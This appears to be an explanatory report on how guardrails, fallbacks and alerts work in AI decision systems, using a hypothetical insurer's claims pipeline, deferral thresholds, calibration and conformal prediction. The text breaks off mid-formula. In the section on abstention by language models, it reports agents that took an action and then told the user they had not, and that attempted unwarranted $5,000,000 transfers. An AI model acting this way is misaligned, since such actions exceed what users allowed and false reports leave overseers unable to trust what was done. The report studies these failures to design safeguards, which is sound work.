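# Fallbacks, alerts and guardrails in AI decision systems: how they are built and where they fail

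## What fallbacks, alerts and guardrails do in a decision system

A decision system is software that uses a model to make or prepare decisions, together with the rules, people and processes around the model. Organisations use such systems to decide who gets a loan, an insurance policy or a job. They also use them to score prisoners for parole and to run social services (Caetano, Davis and colleagues, *De-Risking Automated Decisions*, 2022). A person may still make the final decision. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers any system that makes or supports an administrative decision at any point in the process, even when an officer has the final say.

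Models get cases wrong, and the software around them breaks. A mitigation is any measure meant to make the resulting harm less likely or less severe, and a safeguard is a mitigation that engineers build into the system's design. One common safeguard is the guardrail, a check outside the model that can change, hold or block an input, an output or an action. Another is the fallback, a different way of handling a case when the normal way fails or is unsuitable. An alert is a message sent to get a person to look at something or act on it.

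### One insurance claim, from form to letter

A hypothetical insurer's claims system makes 100,000 decisions in a ten-hour day. The insurer's figures are invented and stay the same throughout this report. Before any safeguard acts, 0.1% of the decisions, or 100 a day, are seriously wrong. For example, the system might refuse a valid claim or make a large payment to a fraudster. It passes 4% of cases, or 4,000 a day, to human reviewers, and each of these cases is called a referral.

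If the system chose which cases to refer at random, the reviewers would see about four of the 100 bad decisions. Even perfect selection would send them 3,900 cases that the system would have got right on its own, along with all 100 bad ones.

The insurer builds its model the way Caetano and colleagues describe for a bank. The bank runs a learning algorithm on the records of past customers, including whether they repaid their loans. The resulting model takes a new applicant's history and returns the probability that this person will repay. The insurer does the same with past claims, and its model returns the probability that a new claim is valid.

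A policyholder reports a burst pipe and types the repair cost as $24,000 instead of $2,400. The form is the input. The model gives the claim a score of 0.25, but would have given it 0.95 with the correct figure. The decision rule, written by the insurer's managers, is to pay claims that score 0.90 or above, refuse those below 0.30 and refer the rest. The system refuses the claim, and the policyholder gets a letter and cannot pay the plumber. The last stage is correction, which doesn't always happen. In this case she phones, someone fixes the figure and runs the claim again, and the money arrives three weeks late.

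An experienced claims handler would probably have questioned the $24,000. Caetano and colleagues make the same point about loan applications. A bank manager who sees an implausible income on the form asks about it, whereas software checks it only if someone has programmed it to.

A guardrail could do this job at two points. It could compare the typed amount with the plumber's invoice before the model scores the claim, and hold the claim if the two are far apart. It could also act after the decision rule, stopping any refusal of a claim above $10,000 from going out without a reviewer's signature. A held claim still has to be settled, so the fallback sends it to a reviewer, who reads the invoice and decides.

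The alert tracks the flow of cases rather than this one policyholder's claim. For example, if the guardrail normally holds 1% of claims and that share climbs to 9% within an hour, the alert sends a message to the engineer on duty. A fault in the web form is a more likely cause than so many people suddenly mistyping their repair costs.

A broken form is an example of a common cause, meaning one event that affects many cases at once, or that sets off or disables many safeguards. Caetano and colleagues consider this one of the main differences between automated and human decisions, because a software error can reach every customer immediately, whereas a careless clerk spoils only their own cases. They cite Google's January 2016 software update to its Nest thermostats, which reportedly drained the batteries of many devices and left people without heating in midwinter. The hypothetical insurer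 handles 10,000 claims an hour, so a fault that lasts an hour can affect 10,000 people.

A decision can also be corrected before it takes effect. Caetano and colleagues recommend showing people the data and the provisional decision, with an easy way to point out mistakes. In their example, a number plate detection system mistook the writing on somebody's T-shirt for a motorist's plate, and the motorist received a fine. The motorist also received the photographs, and a phone call was enough to cancel the fine before it was paid.

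### Trigger, action, destination, owner

Four entries describe any of these safeguards. The trigger is the condition that sets it off. The action is what then happens. The destination is whoever or whatever receives the case, and the owner is the named person answerable for the safeguard working. For the burst pipe, the entries might look like this (a real record would put a person's name in the last column, not a job title):

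| Safeguard | Trigger | Action | Destination | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrail | Typed amount is more than double the invoice | Hold the claim before scoring | Reviewers' queue | Head of claims controls |
| Fallback | A held claim arrives in the queue | A person decides instead of the system | Reviewer on the property team | Claims operations manager |
| Alert | More than 3% of claims on hold in any hour | Send the count and ten sample claims | Engineer on duty | Head of monitoring |

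*Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar format for AI systems that run operations such as supply chains. A system would be allowed to act more freely only once each safety property has a measurable signal, an action fixed in advance and a person clearly assigned to handle escalated problems.

Older industries have worked this way for some time, using what they call trigger action response plans. EPA Victoria's *Preparing a risk management and monitoring program* (2026), guidance from an Australian environmental regulator, gives examples in which a green result stays with the site's environmental manager, an amber one goes to executives and a red one to the regulator. It also asks for a deadline on each action, such as seven days to take a new sample. WorkSafe WA's *Principal mining hazard management plan* requires a mine's plan to set out what workers,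 supervisors and mine managers should each do at every trigger level.

Destination deserves its own entry because it is easy to forget. "Hold the claim" sounds complete and is quick to build, but if nobody is assigned to read held claims, the policyholder is in effect refused without being told. A missing owner causes harm more slowly. Caetano and colleagues point to Australia's royal commission into banking, where at least two of the consumer lending cases involved errors in automated systems that persisted for a significant period without any accountable person noticing them or taking adequate action.

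### Blocks, misses and breakdowns

Guardrails differ in how strictly they block actions. The user cannot override a hard block. For example, the claims system will not pay more than the policy's limit. A soft block is a warning that the user can dismiss, such as a message telling a clerk that the repair firm changed its bank account last week. Some designs have more levels. *MAS-Guard* (2026), a guardrail design for groups of AI agents (language models that act through software tools), can allow an event, send the agent feedback without blocking, pause until the user approves, or block the event outright. The pause works as a soft block because the user can approve the action. When several checks give different outcomes for the same event, *MAS-Guard* applies the most restrictive one.

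Any of these checks can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a safeguard firing when nothing is wrong, as when the insurer holds a genuine $60,000 claim for a burnt-out kitchen because the sum is unusual. A false negative is a safeguard missing a real problem, as when a forged invoice matches the typed amount exactly and the claim passes. Precision is the share of alerts or blocks that are justified. If 200 claims go on hold and 50 of them have a real problem, precision is 25%. Precision and the rates of both errors change over time as repair prices rise, people buy different cars and fraudsters learn. Such changes in the data, or in its relation to the outcome, are called drift, and they can make a model less accurate even if nobody changes the code.

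A safeguard can itself break. Suppose the program that compares claims with invoices crashes. If it fails open, claims continue without the check, and the policyholder with the extra zero is refused after all. If it fails closed, every claim stops until somebody repairs the program. Failing closed is probably the careful choice for a payment of $500,000, but that is much less clear for the whole flow of claims. One hour of it would put 10,000 claims on hold, as many as the reviewers normally receive in two and a half days, and most of those claims would be good. Failing open avoids this delay, but the failure can go unnoticed by anyone outside.

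### How each one leans on the others

That last weakness is a reason to attach an alert to a guardrail. A hold rate of 9% suggests a broken form, and a rate of 0% suggests that the check has stopped running. The guardrail also needs a fallback to handle the cases it stops. The fallback has limited capacity, and counting incoming cases is the only way to keep it from being overloaded.

Naik, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GuardianAgentBench*, built and tested a chain of this kind for AI agents. Their guardrails intercept each tool call (a request by the agent to run software, for example to issue a refund or make a calendar booking) before it executes. A faulty call goes back to the agent with an explanation, such as "Missing required parameter user_id", and the agent revises its plan and tries again. After a set number of failed attempts, the guardrail blocks the call permanently and alerts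 a person, who receives the full interaction history and the guardrail's feedback.

Across six language models, the guardrails prevented 19.9% of the failures that would otherwise have occurred, with a false positive rate of 0.5%. Seven of the eight authors work at Vectara, whose agent platform is one of the three in the benchmark, and they call the guardrails a proof of concept. Even if the result is accurate, about four in five failures remain. At the volume of the insurer's claims system, a 0.5% false positive rate would stop about 500 sound claims a day, five times the number of seriously wrong decisions.

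Fallbacks are the part that organisations are most tempted to leave for later, assuming that somebody will step in. Dai and colleagues insist that a fallback is "a designed operating regime, not an improvised human response". In their scheme, a breach of a hard threshold narrows what the system may do, repeated breaches move it to a more conservative way of operating, and a sustained high-risk state means that a person must authorise each commitment. Setting the thresholds involves trading off missed problems, false alarms, delay and the reviewers' workload. Canada's rules for government include some of these ideas. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* calls for continuity measures and for systems that allow human intervention when appropriate.

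Engineers also distinguish a fallback from a failover, which is a switch to another copy of the same component. If the server that runs the claims model fails, an identical server can take over. This doesn't help if the model itself is bad, because the copy returns the same wrong scores. A fallback has to use something different, such as a reviewer or a short list of fixed rules. If there is no time for either, the system enters a safe stop, which limits harm when it cannot continue. For example, a driverless car pulls over and parks.

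### Around the model

Fallbacks, alerts and guardrails are design-level measures, meaning that engineers build them around the model. For example, the insurer could build its software so that it cannot send a refusal of a claim above $10,000 until a reviewer has signed it. Other ways to deal with wrongful refusals of large claims include retraining the model on more of them or writing a policy that tells staff to take care with them.

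*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) gives the best evidence here for why it matters whether a rule is enforced in software or only taught to the model. A typical rule in the paper is "refunds above $50 require approval". Training makes a model less likely to break such a rule, and better models break fewer. On τ²-Bench, a test of customer service agents, moving from GPT-4o to GPT-5 cut the share of runs with a violation from 52% to 20%. Both models are now old, but the argument doesn't depend on the exact rate. A business that must never pay an unapproved refund needs payment software that blocks it, because neither training nor instructions in the prompt can guarantee that. In the same test, an airline agent could cancel a flight the customer had already taken, because the rule against this existed only in the prompt.

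Hong and colleagues studied three benchmarks with explicit rules and found that fixed checks could enforce 74% of the requirements. But of the 80 benchmarks they reviewed, 85% contained no requirement precise enough to verify. "Never refuse a valid claim" would also be too vague for a fixed check to enforce, so the insurer needs reviewers as well.

### Where safeguards sit among proposals for AI

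Fallbacks, alerts and guardrails are a modest part of what people have proposed for reducing AI risks. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) is a review from the research group MIT FutureTech and its partners. The reviewers extracted 831 separate mitigations from 13 frameworks published between 2023 and 2025, and sorted all but 16 of the mitigations into four categories.

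| Category | Mitigations | Share | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational process | 295 | 36% | Audits, monitoring after launch, incident response |
| Governance and oversight | 248 | 30% | Risk committees, whistleblower protection |
| Transparency and accountability | 171 | 21% | Model documentation, appeals |
| Technical and security | 101 | 12% | Input and output filters, protection against theft of the model |

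The three safeguards fall into two of these categories. Guardrails are mostly technical, under model safety engineering (38 mitigations) and content safety controls (22). Alerts fit best under monitoring after deployment (50), an operational process. Incident response and recovery (30) is also operational, and includes emergency shutdown and rollback, the return to an earlier version. Together these four groups hold 140 mitigations, about 17% of the total, compared with 127 for testing and auditing alone. The safeguards' actual share is smaller, because the four groups also contain things like watermarks for synthetic images.

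The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025), an earlier summary of the same review, warns that how often a measure comes up does not show how important it is or how many organisations have adopted it, so the table should not be read as a ranking. The 13 documents also deal mainly with developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and the review left out measures for particular sectors, so an insurer looking for advice on where to send a held claim will probably find little.

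The list also comes entirely from published proposals. Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, instead studied responses to reported incidents, using 9,705 entries from three AI incident databases, each represented by one news article. They had to add four categories to the MIT scheme for the responses they found: restrictions on a product or feature, legal action, financial remedies, and denial. In each database, 37% to 42% of responses fell into these new categories. But news coverage favours lawsuits and public statements, while companies mostly keep engineering fixes and monitoring changes internal, so these shares are weak evidence of how often anyone added a guardrail or fallback after an incident.

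## When a system should hand a case over

The insurer's managers used their judgement to set the two cut-offs, 0.90 for paying a claim and 0.30 for refusing one. They could have set better cut-offs by working out the costs of mistakes and reviews, and those cut-offs would have sent the burst-pipe claim to a reviewer.

### The cost rule

Let p be the probability that the system's decision on a claim is wrong, and C the cost of a wrong decision. If the system decides, the expected loss is p × C. A review costs r in staff time, and reviewers also make mistakes, at a rate h, so a referral costs r + h × C. The insurer should hand the claim over when

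p × C > r + h × C, which is the same as p > r/C + h.

Suppose a wrong decision costs the insurer $500 on average, counting both small mistakes, such as a modest underpayment, and the 100 serious ones a day. A review costs $20 and reviewers get 4% of their cases wrong. The threshold is then 20/500 + 0.04, or 8%.

The model gave the burst-pipe claim a 0.25 probability of being valid, so refusing it had an expected cost of $125, against $40 for a referral. Under the cost rule, the system would pay claims that score above 0.92, refuse those below 0.08 and refer everything in between. The managers' cut-off allowed the system to refuse claims with much too high a probability of being valid.

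The threshold for handing a case over falls as mistakes become more costly, from 24% when a mistake costs $100 to 4.4% when it costs $5,000. It never drops below 4%, however large the claim, because below that point the reviewer is more likely to be wrong than the system.

*Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) traces most work on this problem to two papers by C. K. Chow, from 1957 and 1970. Chow's rule, which has no separate reviewer, sets a penalty c for declining to decide, on a scale where the penalty for a mistake is 1. It declines whenever the most probable answer has a probability below 1 − c. The insurer's c is 0.08. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) lets the penalty vary from case to case, so the rule can account for reviewers who are better at some claims than others.

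The system only has to place each case on the correct side of the cut-off, so it doesn't need an exact probability for every case. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that when c is 0.2, it makes no difference whether the probability is above 0.88 or above 0.96. Errors near the cut-off do matter, however. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule is not optimal when the probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate cut-off for each class. The insurer would then tune one cut-off for payments and another for refusals.

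### Reading a threshold off the risk-coverage curve

Coverage is the share of cases that the system decides itself. Selective risk is the error rate among those cases:

coverage = cases the system decides / all cases

selective risk = wrong decisions by the system / cases the system decides

To draw the curve, as *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) describes it, an analyst sorts test cases by confidence, keeps the most confident fraction and computes the error rate among them, then repeats this for every fraction. The test cases need known right answers. For the insurer, a day's claims might give these points:

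| Claims referred | Coverage | Wrong decisions by the system | Selective risk | Error rate in the last batch referred | Total daily cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1,500 | 1.50% | – | $750,000 |
| 2,000 | 98% | 1,000 | 1.02% | 25% | $580,000 |
| 4,000 | 96% | 780 | 0.81% | 11% | $550,000 |
| 6,000 | 94% | 660 | 0.70% | 6% | $570,000 |
| 10,000 | 90% | 500 | 0.56% | 4% | $650,000 |

The total cost, counting $20 for each review and $500 for each mistake by the system or a reviewer, is lowest at 4,000 referrals. The second batch of 2,000 claims is worth reviewing because its 11% error rate is above the 8% break-even rate, but the third batch's error rate is only 6%. The insurer therefore sets its confidence threshold to refer the 4,000 claims with the lowest confidence scores.

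Some organisations start from a target risk instead. If managers want a selective risk of at most 0.75%, they find the coverage where the curve reaches that level (about 95%) and use the confidence score at that point as the threshold. However, the risk measured on a test sample can be lower than the true risk by chance. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) uses an algorithm that takes a target risk and an accepted chance of missing it, and returns a threshold with a margin for sampling error.

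Sarah Verboom and colleagues published a large test of this kind of hand-over in breast cancer screening in the journal *Radiology* in 2025. Their AI model gave each mammogram a probability of malignancy and an estimate of its own uncertainty. According to Healthcare in Europe, a confident low score counted as normal, a confident high score meant recalling the woman for tests, and two radiologists read everything else. The test used 41,469 mammograms from 15,522 women, taken between 2003 and 2018, according to AuntMinnie's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*. The radiologists' workload fell by about 38% with no change in recalls or detected cancers, as reported in Radiology Business' *‘Hybrid’ AI reading strategy cuts radiologists’ mammography workload by nearly 40%*. These were old scans, so no patient's care depended on the rule. A researcher quoted by the radiology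 society RSNA said "We're not there yet" about sending women home without a radiologist ever looking at the scan.

The 38% also depends on where the researchers set the threshold. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a meta-analysis, reports workload reductions of 38% to 63% but does not average them, because it treats the saving as "a configuration parameter, not a property of the technology".

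### Calibration

All of this assumes that the model's confidence is a reliable guide to whether it is right. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, when it reports 95% confidence, it should be right about 95% of those claims. In symbols, P(correct | confidence = q) = q for every q.

Suppose the insurer's model reports 95% confidence on a group of claims but is right on only 80% of them. Based on the reported confidence, p is 5%, which is below the 8% threshold, so the system decides the claims itself instead of referring them. The insurer expects to lose $25 on each, compared with $40 for a referral. But p is actually 20% and the expected loss is $100, so each claim costs an average of $60 more than a referral would have. At 1,000 of these claims a day, the extra cost is $60,000 a day.

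An analyst can find this fault by collecting past claims with a reported confidence near 95% and counting the mistakes. A common repair, temperature scaling, converts each confidence to log-odds (the logarithm of the odds of being right), divides by a constant fitted on held-out cases and converts the result back. Here the constant is about 2.1, which turns 95% into 80% and 99% into 90%. Only claims with an original confidence above about 99.4% would stay with the system, so the repair might send reviewers far more work than they can handle.

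In a two-way decision like this one, temperature scaling doesn't change the order of the claims, so it doesn't change the risk-coverage curve either. Calibration and ranking are separate qualities. If the insurer's model gave every claim a confidence of 98.5%, it would be perfectly calibrated, since it gets 1.5% wrong, but useless for choosing which claims to refer.

A model's stated confidence can still help rank very hard tasks by how likely it is to solve them. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick open conjectures in geometry that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling, and state a probability for each. It then attempted the 87 that survived an audit. In pairs of one settled and one unsettled conjecture, the model had given the settled one the higher probability about 71% of the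 time, compared with 50% by chance.

The confidence that language models state is less reliable as a probability. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 leading models for their confidence and scored them by the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several did worse than a calibrated random baseline. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and Bien, 2026) found that models were overconfident on average, most of all on hard tests, and underconfident on the easiest ones. This is a bad pattern for a hand-over rule, because the rule would refer easy cases and keep hard ones. The position paper *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) offers one explanation, which is that a model learns from text how people express confidence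 but not how often the model itself is right.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces the single confidence figure with a set of answers that past cases cannot rule out. In the version that Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues turn into a hand-over rule, the insurer would proceed like this:

1. It sets aside 10,000 past claims with known right answers, which the model never trained on.
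2. For each one it computes how strange the right answer looked to the model, for example 1 minus the probability the model gave it.
3. For a new claim it tries out both answers, "valid" and "invalid", and computes the strangeness of each.
4. It keeps an answer if more than a chosen share ε of the past claims were at least as strange. Here ε is 1%.
5. If exactly one answer survives, the system acts on it. Otherwise a reviewer gets the claim.

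If the model scores a claim at 0.85, "valid" has a strangeness of 0.15 and "invalid" has a strangeness of 0.85. If 4% of past claims were at least as strange as "valid" and only 0.3% were at least as strange as "invalid", the system keeps only "valid" in the set of possible answers and pays the claim. For a claim scored at 0.60, the shares might be 1.9% and 1.2%, so both answers stay in the set and the system hands the claim over. The set can also be empty, which means that neither answer resembles anything in the past claims.

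The set is guaranteed to contain the right answer with probability at least 1 − ε, however bad the model is. (Papers on the method call this probability "coverage", which is also the term for the share of cases the system decides.) The guarantee assumes only that the old and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, so it no longer holds when the data drift.

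People often read more into the guarantee than it contains. It doesn't bound the error rate among the cases the system keeps. A set with both answers can never be wrong and an empty set always is, so

error rate among single answers = (ε − share of empty sets) / share of single answers.

If ε is 5%, no set is empty, and half the cases get both answers, then the system is wrong on 10% of the cases it decides. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues found that earlier papers had used inconsistent and incorrect formulas for this rate. Their formula also needs a correction when the insurer calibrates once on a finite sample, as it would in practice. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) points out that the guarantee is an average over all the calibration samples an organisation might have drawn, so performance can be much worse with an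 unlucky sample.

The guarantee is also an average across people. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) gives the example of a skin clinic where 95% of patients are white and 5% are black. A 90% guarantee can hold there even if the method includes the right answer for 92% of white patients but only 62% of black patients. On a real set of skin images, the method met its overall target but included the right answer too rarely for melanoma, the diagnosis that matters most.

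### Unfamiliar inputs

A system can hand a case over because the case is ambiguous or because the model's training data contained little like it. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey by Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), calls these ambiguity rejection and novelty rejection. A plain confidence threshold is better suited to ambiguity, because many models report high confidence on cases far from their training data. A model trained on house claims, for example, may report 0.97 confidence on a claim for a sunken houseboat.

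A novelty detector measures how far a new case lies from the training cases, without using the model's answer. It refers the case to a reviewer if the distance exceeds a cut-off based on the distances of ordinary held-out cases. If the insurer sets the cut-off at the 99th percentile, about 1,000 ordinary claims a day will exceed it, equal to a quarter of what the reviewers receive now. The method assumes that the measured features are the ones that matter and that unfamiliar cases are riskier than familiar ones. It would probably have missed the burst-pipe claim, because many genuine claims are for $24,000.

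### Learning to defer

The cost rule uses a single error rate for reviewers, but they may get 1% of paperwork disputes wrong and 15% of storm claims that depend on blurry photographs. Learning to defer estimates the reviewers' error rate h(x) for each case x, and the system refers the case when p(x) > r/C + h(x). The threshold is then 5% for the paperwork dispute and 19% for the storm claim. If the model has a 10% chance of error on each, the system refers the dispute and keeps the storm claim, whereas the single 8% threshold would refer both.

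According to *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025), early deferral methods estimated the model's and the expert's confidence separately and gave the case to whichever was more confident. Later methods train the model and the hand-over rule together, so that training focuses the model on cases the expert handles badly. With either approach, an insurer needs records of its reviewers' decisions on claims where it later learned the right answer, and most organisations have few such records.

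Much of this work also assumes that the same expert serves in training and in use, and that the expert's reliability stays constant. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) drops the second assumption, since people tire over a working day. Its method tracks how often the expert has recently been right. It outperformed standard learning to defer on image classification, chest X-rays and hate speech, though the paper calls for data from real working sessions. A long queue or reviewers who just agree with the machine would also change h.

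### Abstention by language models

A language model can also trigger the handover itself by abstaining, which means declining to answer or act. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, such as what dose to give a dog when the prescription is per kilogram and the dog's weight is missing. Larger models were barely better at abstaining. Additional training in step-by-step reasoning made abstention worse by 24% on average, and models often invented the missing facts. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models represent internally whether a problem is solvable but fail to act on that information.

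Those models are old now, and the best current ones are much better on factual questions. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* subtracts wrong answers from right ones and doesn't penalise abstention. Claude Fable 5.2 leads with a score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. That implies it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly, which is more than half of those it didn't get right. For two versions of Gemini 4, that share was only 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, had the third-lowest share at 8%, so a model can be good at abstaining even if it has little factual knowledge.

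*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 263 pairs of tasks to test whether AI agents act only when they should. The two tasks in a pair differ in one detail, which makes it right to act in one and wrong in the other. An agent scores only if it gets both right, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero. The best of the 17 models tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both tasks right in 59.5% of pairs. On average, the models acted correctly in 80.6% of the tasks where they should act and abstained in 59.1% of those where they should not.

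When the warning sign appeared only during the task, 74% of the failures came after the agent had read it in a tool's output. In 2.6% of the runs that called for abstention, the agent took the action and then told the user it had not taken it. Three models tried to transfer $5,000,000 and failed only because the simulated account's balance was too low. Newer models may do better, but the insurer should still use a guardrail for a payment of that size.

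Developers can train abstention directly. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) reward a success with 1, an error with 0 and a fallback with a value c in between. A model that maximises this reward should fall back whenever its chance of success is below c, which is Chow's rule again. Ordinary training methods often failed to produce this behaviour. In one maze, the model could try for a hard goal or fall back to an easy safe square. When c was 0.3 or above, it soon went to the safe square every time. Once it almost never tried for the goal, it had almost no successes to learn from.

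Arora and colleagues propose maximising (1 − c) × log P(success) + c × log(1 − P(error)). The first term falls without limit as success becomes rare, so the model still has an incentive to keep trying. On competition mathematics, a model with 4 billion parameters cut its error rate from 79.1% to 8.9%, while its success rate fell by 3.1 percentage points. The model now declined nearly three quarters of the problems, and about a third of the answers it still gave were wrong. In the game Minesweeper, training with a fallback reward also raised success, from 67.4% to 77.4%. They did not test coding agents or long tasks.

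### Confident errors under drift

Suppose the insurer changes its policy wording so that slow leaks no longer count as burst pipes. The model was trained under the old wording and keeps scoring slow leaks at 0.97, which is too high for the confidence threshold to trigger a hand-over. The claims look the same as last year's, so a novelty detector doesn't flag them. The past claims used for conformal prediction were labelled under the old wording, as were the records used to train a learned hand-over rule.

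These triggers all compare a new case with past cases, which are no longer a guide to the right answer. The insurer can still find the problem by sending reviewers a random sample of the claims the system is confident about. If it sent 200 a day, or 5% of the reviewers' usual load, it would normally expect them to find one or two mistakes a day. If the error rate on these claims rose to 5%, it would expect ten.

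### Unequal effects across groups

Handing over uncertain cases nearly always raises average accuracy on the rest. But Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, found that it can raise accuracy only a little, or even lower it, for the group on which the model was already least accurate. They tested five datasets of photos, X-rays and text. When a model judging whether one sentence follows from another handed over the least certain half of its cases, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% for the worst group and from 77% to 95% for the next worst. When a model identified hair colour in photos, accuracy for the worst group fell as more cases were handed over.

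Handing over the least confident cases can lower accuracy on the rest if the model is confident in its wrong answers. Models pick up shortcuts, such as treating a chest tube in an X-ray as a sign of fluid around the lung, because patients with known fluid usually have one. Patients with fluid and no tube then get confident wrong answers, and they are the ones most likely to be undiagnosed. If a model gets 60 of 100 cases right, and its 40 least confident cases include 30 of those, handing over the 40 leaves 30 right and 30 wrong. Accuracy drops from 60% on all the cases to 50% on the remaining ones.

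The system's mistakes in that group still fall from 40 to 30. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) reports generalized risk, which reflects this drop because it divides the system's mistakes by all cases, including those it handed over. Whether the group ends up worse off depends on the reviewers. If they are good and quick, every group gains, but the other groups gain more. If a referral means weeks of waiting, the group may be harmed by both the system's confident mistakes and a share of the delays.

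When Jones and colleagues first trained the model to be about equally accurate for every group, abstention helped all of them, but this training requires knowing who belongs to which group. A later method, from *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025), changes the hand-over rule so that the system also hands over decisions that look discriminatory. It narrowed the differences in error rates between demographic groups on data about reoffending in Wisconsin.

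Referral rates can differ between groups without being unfair. In *Knowing When to Defer* (2025), a study of models that predict pupils' answers in mathematics, the models abstained at a rate of 19–22% for every gender category, but more often for older year groups (22–29%) than for younger ones (15–18%). The paper attributes the higher rate to harder questions for older pupils and doesn't count it as unfair.

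The choice of confidence score affects how evenly a system answers cases across groups. *The Margin Knows the Background* (Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta, 2026) compared two common scores on three image models set to answer about 80% of cases. The margin is the gap between the model's top two answers, while the top-answer score is the strength of the top answer alone. On photos of birds against land or water, using the margin left the share of cases answered in the least-answered group 13 to 22 percentage points below the overall share. The top-answer score cut this gap to between 4 and 6 points, but the overall error rate rose by about 2 points. On a second dataset, of objects in six settings, the top-answer score raised the error rate in the worst setting by 5 to 7 points and did little to even out the share of cases answered. For one of the three models, adding random noise to the margin gave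 a better trade-off. An organisation that wants fairer referrals therefore has to compare scores on its own cases, group by group.

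## Falling back to a simpler system or a weaker model

A reviewer costs the insurer $20 a claim and is slower than software, so engineers usually try an automated fallback first. They need one most when the software breaks. If the server that runs the claims model stops responding, 10,000 claims an hour keep arriving, and 96% of them would normally never reach a reviewer.

### Where software can send a case

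Engineers have six common options for a claim that the model's server has failed to answer:

| Destination | At the insurer | When it doesn't help |
|---|---|---|
| Retry | Send the claim to the same server again | The server is overloaded |
| Failover | Send it to an identical server | The model itself is at fault |
| Cached answer | Use yesterday's copy of the repair price list | Prices changed overnight |
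| Fixed rule | Pay claims under $1,000 that match an invoice, hold the rest | Most of the claims are large |
| Earlier model version | Go back to last month's model | Both versions read the same broken data |
| Weaker model | Use a small model that reads only five fields of the form | The claim depends on photographs |

Jacob Gabrielson, a senior engineer at AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, would count only the last four as fallbacks, because the first two repeat the same operation. He also describes proactive retry, which sends several copies of a request at once and uses the first answer to arrive.

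A cached answer works for facts that many cases share. The insurer can't cache a decision on a claim it has never seen, but it can cache the price list that the decision depends on. An earlier version of the model makes sense as the fallback when last night's update caused the fault. It wouldn't have helped with the slow leaks that the new policy wording excludes, because the earlier version was also trained on the old wording.

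A weaker model can use the same cut-offs as the main one, 0.92 for paying a claim and 0.08 for refusing it, if its scores are calibrated. But more of its scores will fall between the cut-offs. If 12% do, rather than the usual 4%, reviewers receive 1,200 claims an hour instead of 400.

### Retries and circuit breakers

Retrying takes few resources and often works, because many faults are brief. But when a server is failing from overload, retries add to the load. If the insurer's software makes up to three more attempts for each failed claim, 10,000 claims an hour can become 40,000 requests. The attempts also multiply when several layers of software retry independently. With three layers, each making up to four attempts, the bottom layer can send 64 requests for one claim.

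A circuit breaker is a piece of software that stops calls to a failing component for a while. It has three states, and the settings here are only an example:

- **Closed.** Claims go to the model as normal, and the breaker counts failures. When half of the last 100 calls have failed, it opens.
- **Open.** The breaker sends no claims to the model for 30 seconds. Each claim goes straight to the fallback or returns an error.
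- **Half-open.** After 30 seconds the breaker lets five claims through as a trial. If all five succeed, it closes. If any fails, it opens again for another 30 seconds.

At the insurer's volume, the breaker would open about 18 seconds after the model stopped answering altogether, and about 83 claims would arrive in each open period. The half-open state keeps a newly restarted server from receiving the full load at once.

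In *Will circuit breakers solve my problems?*, Marc Brooker, another AWS engineer, lists two benefits of circuit breakers. Failing early avoids wasting resources on calls that can't succeed, and a website can keep running without an optional feature whose server is down. But he points out that engineers design large systems to fail in parts, and that a breaker can turn a partial failure into a complete one.

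Suppose the insurer runs a separate server for each of four regions, with equal numbers of claims, and a storm overwhelms one of them. A quarter of all calls fail. A breaker set to open at a 50% failure rate never opens, while one set to 20% cuts off the three healthy regions as well. The insurer could give each region its own breaker, but the calling software would then need information about how the servers divide the work. Brooker thinks callers usually don't have this information and mostly shouldn't.

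### Simplex and runtime assurance

A circuit breaker reacts to errors and timeouts, but a model can return a confident wrong answer without producing either. Runtime assurance addresses this by checking the complex system's next action or current state while it runs. Lui Sha and colleagues developed the best-known design, Simplex, at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s.

Simplex has three parts. A complex controller, which may be too complicated to verify, normally operates the machine. A simple controller performs worse, but engineers can prove that it keeps the machine safe if it takes over in any state within a known region. A monitor checks how close the machine is to the edge of that region and switches to the simple controller before the machine leaves it.

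Take a warehouse truck with a learned steering and speed controller. Its top speed v is 4 metres per second and its brakes slow it by a = 2 metres per second squared. The monitor and brakes together need up to t = 0.5 seconds to act. The simple controller only brakes in a straight line, so the monitor must switch when the distance d to the nearest obstacle satisfies
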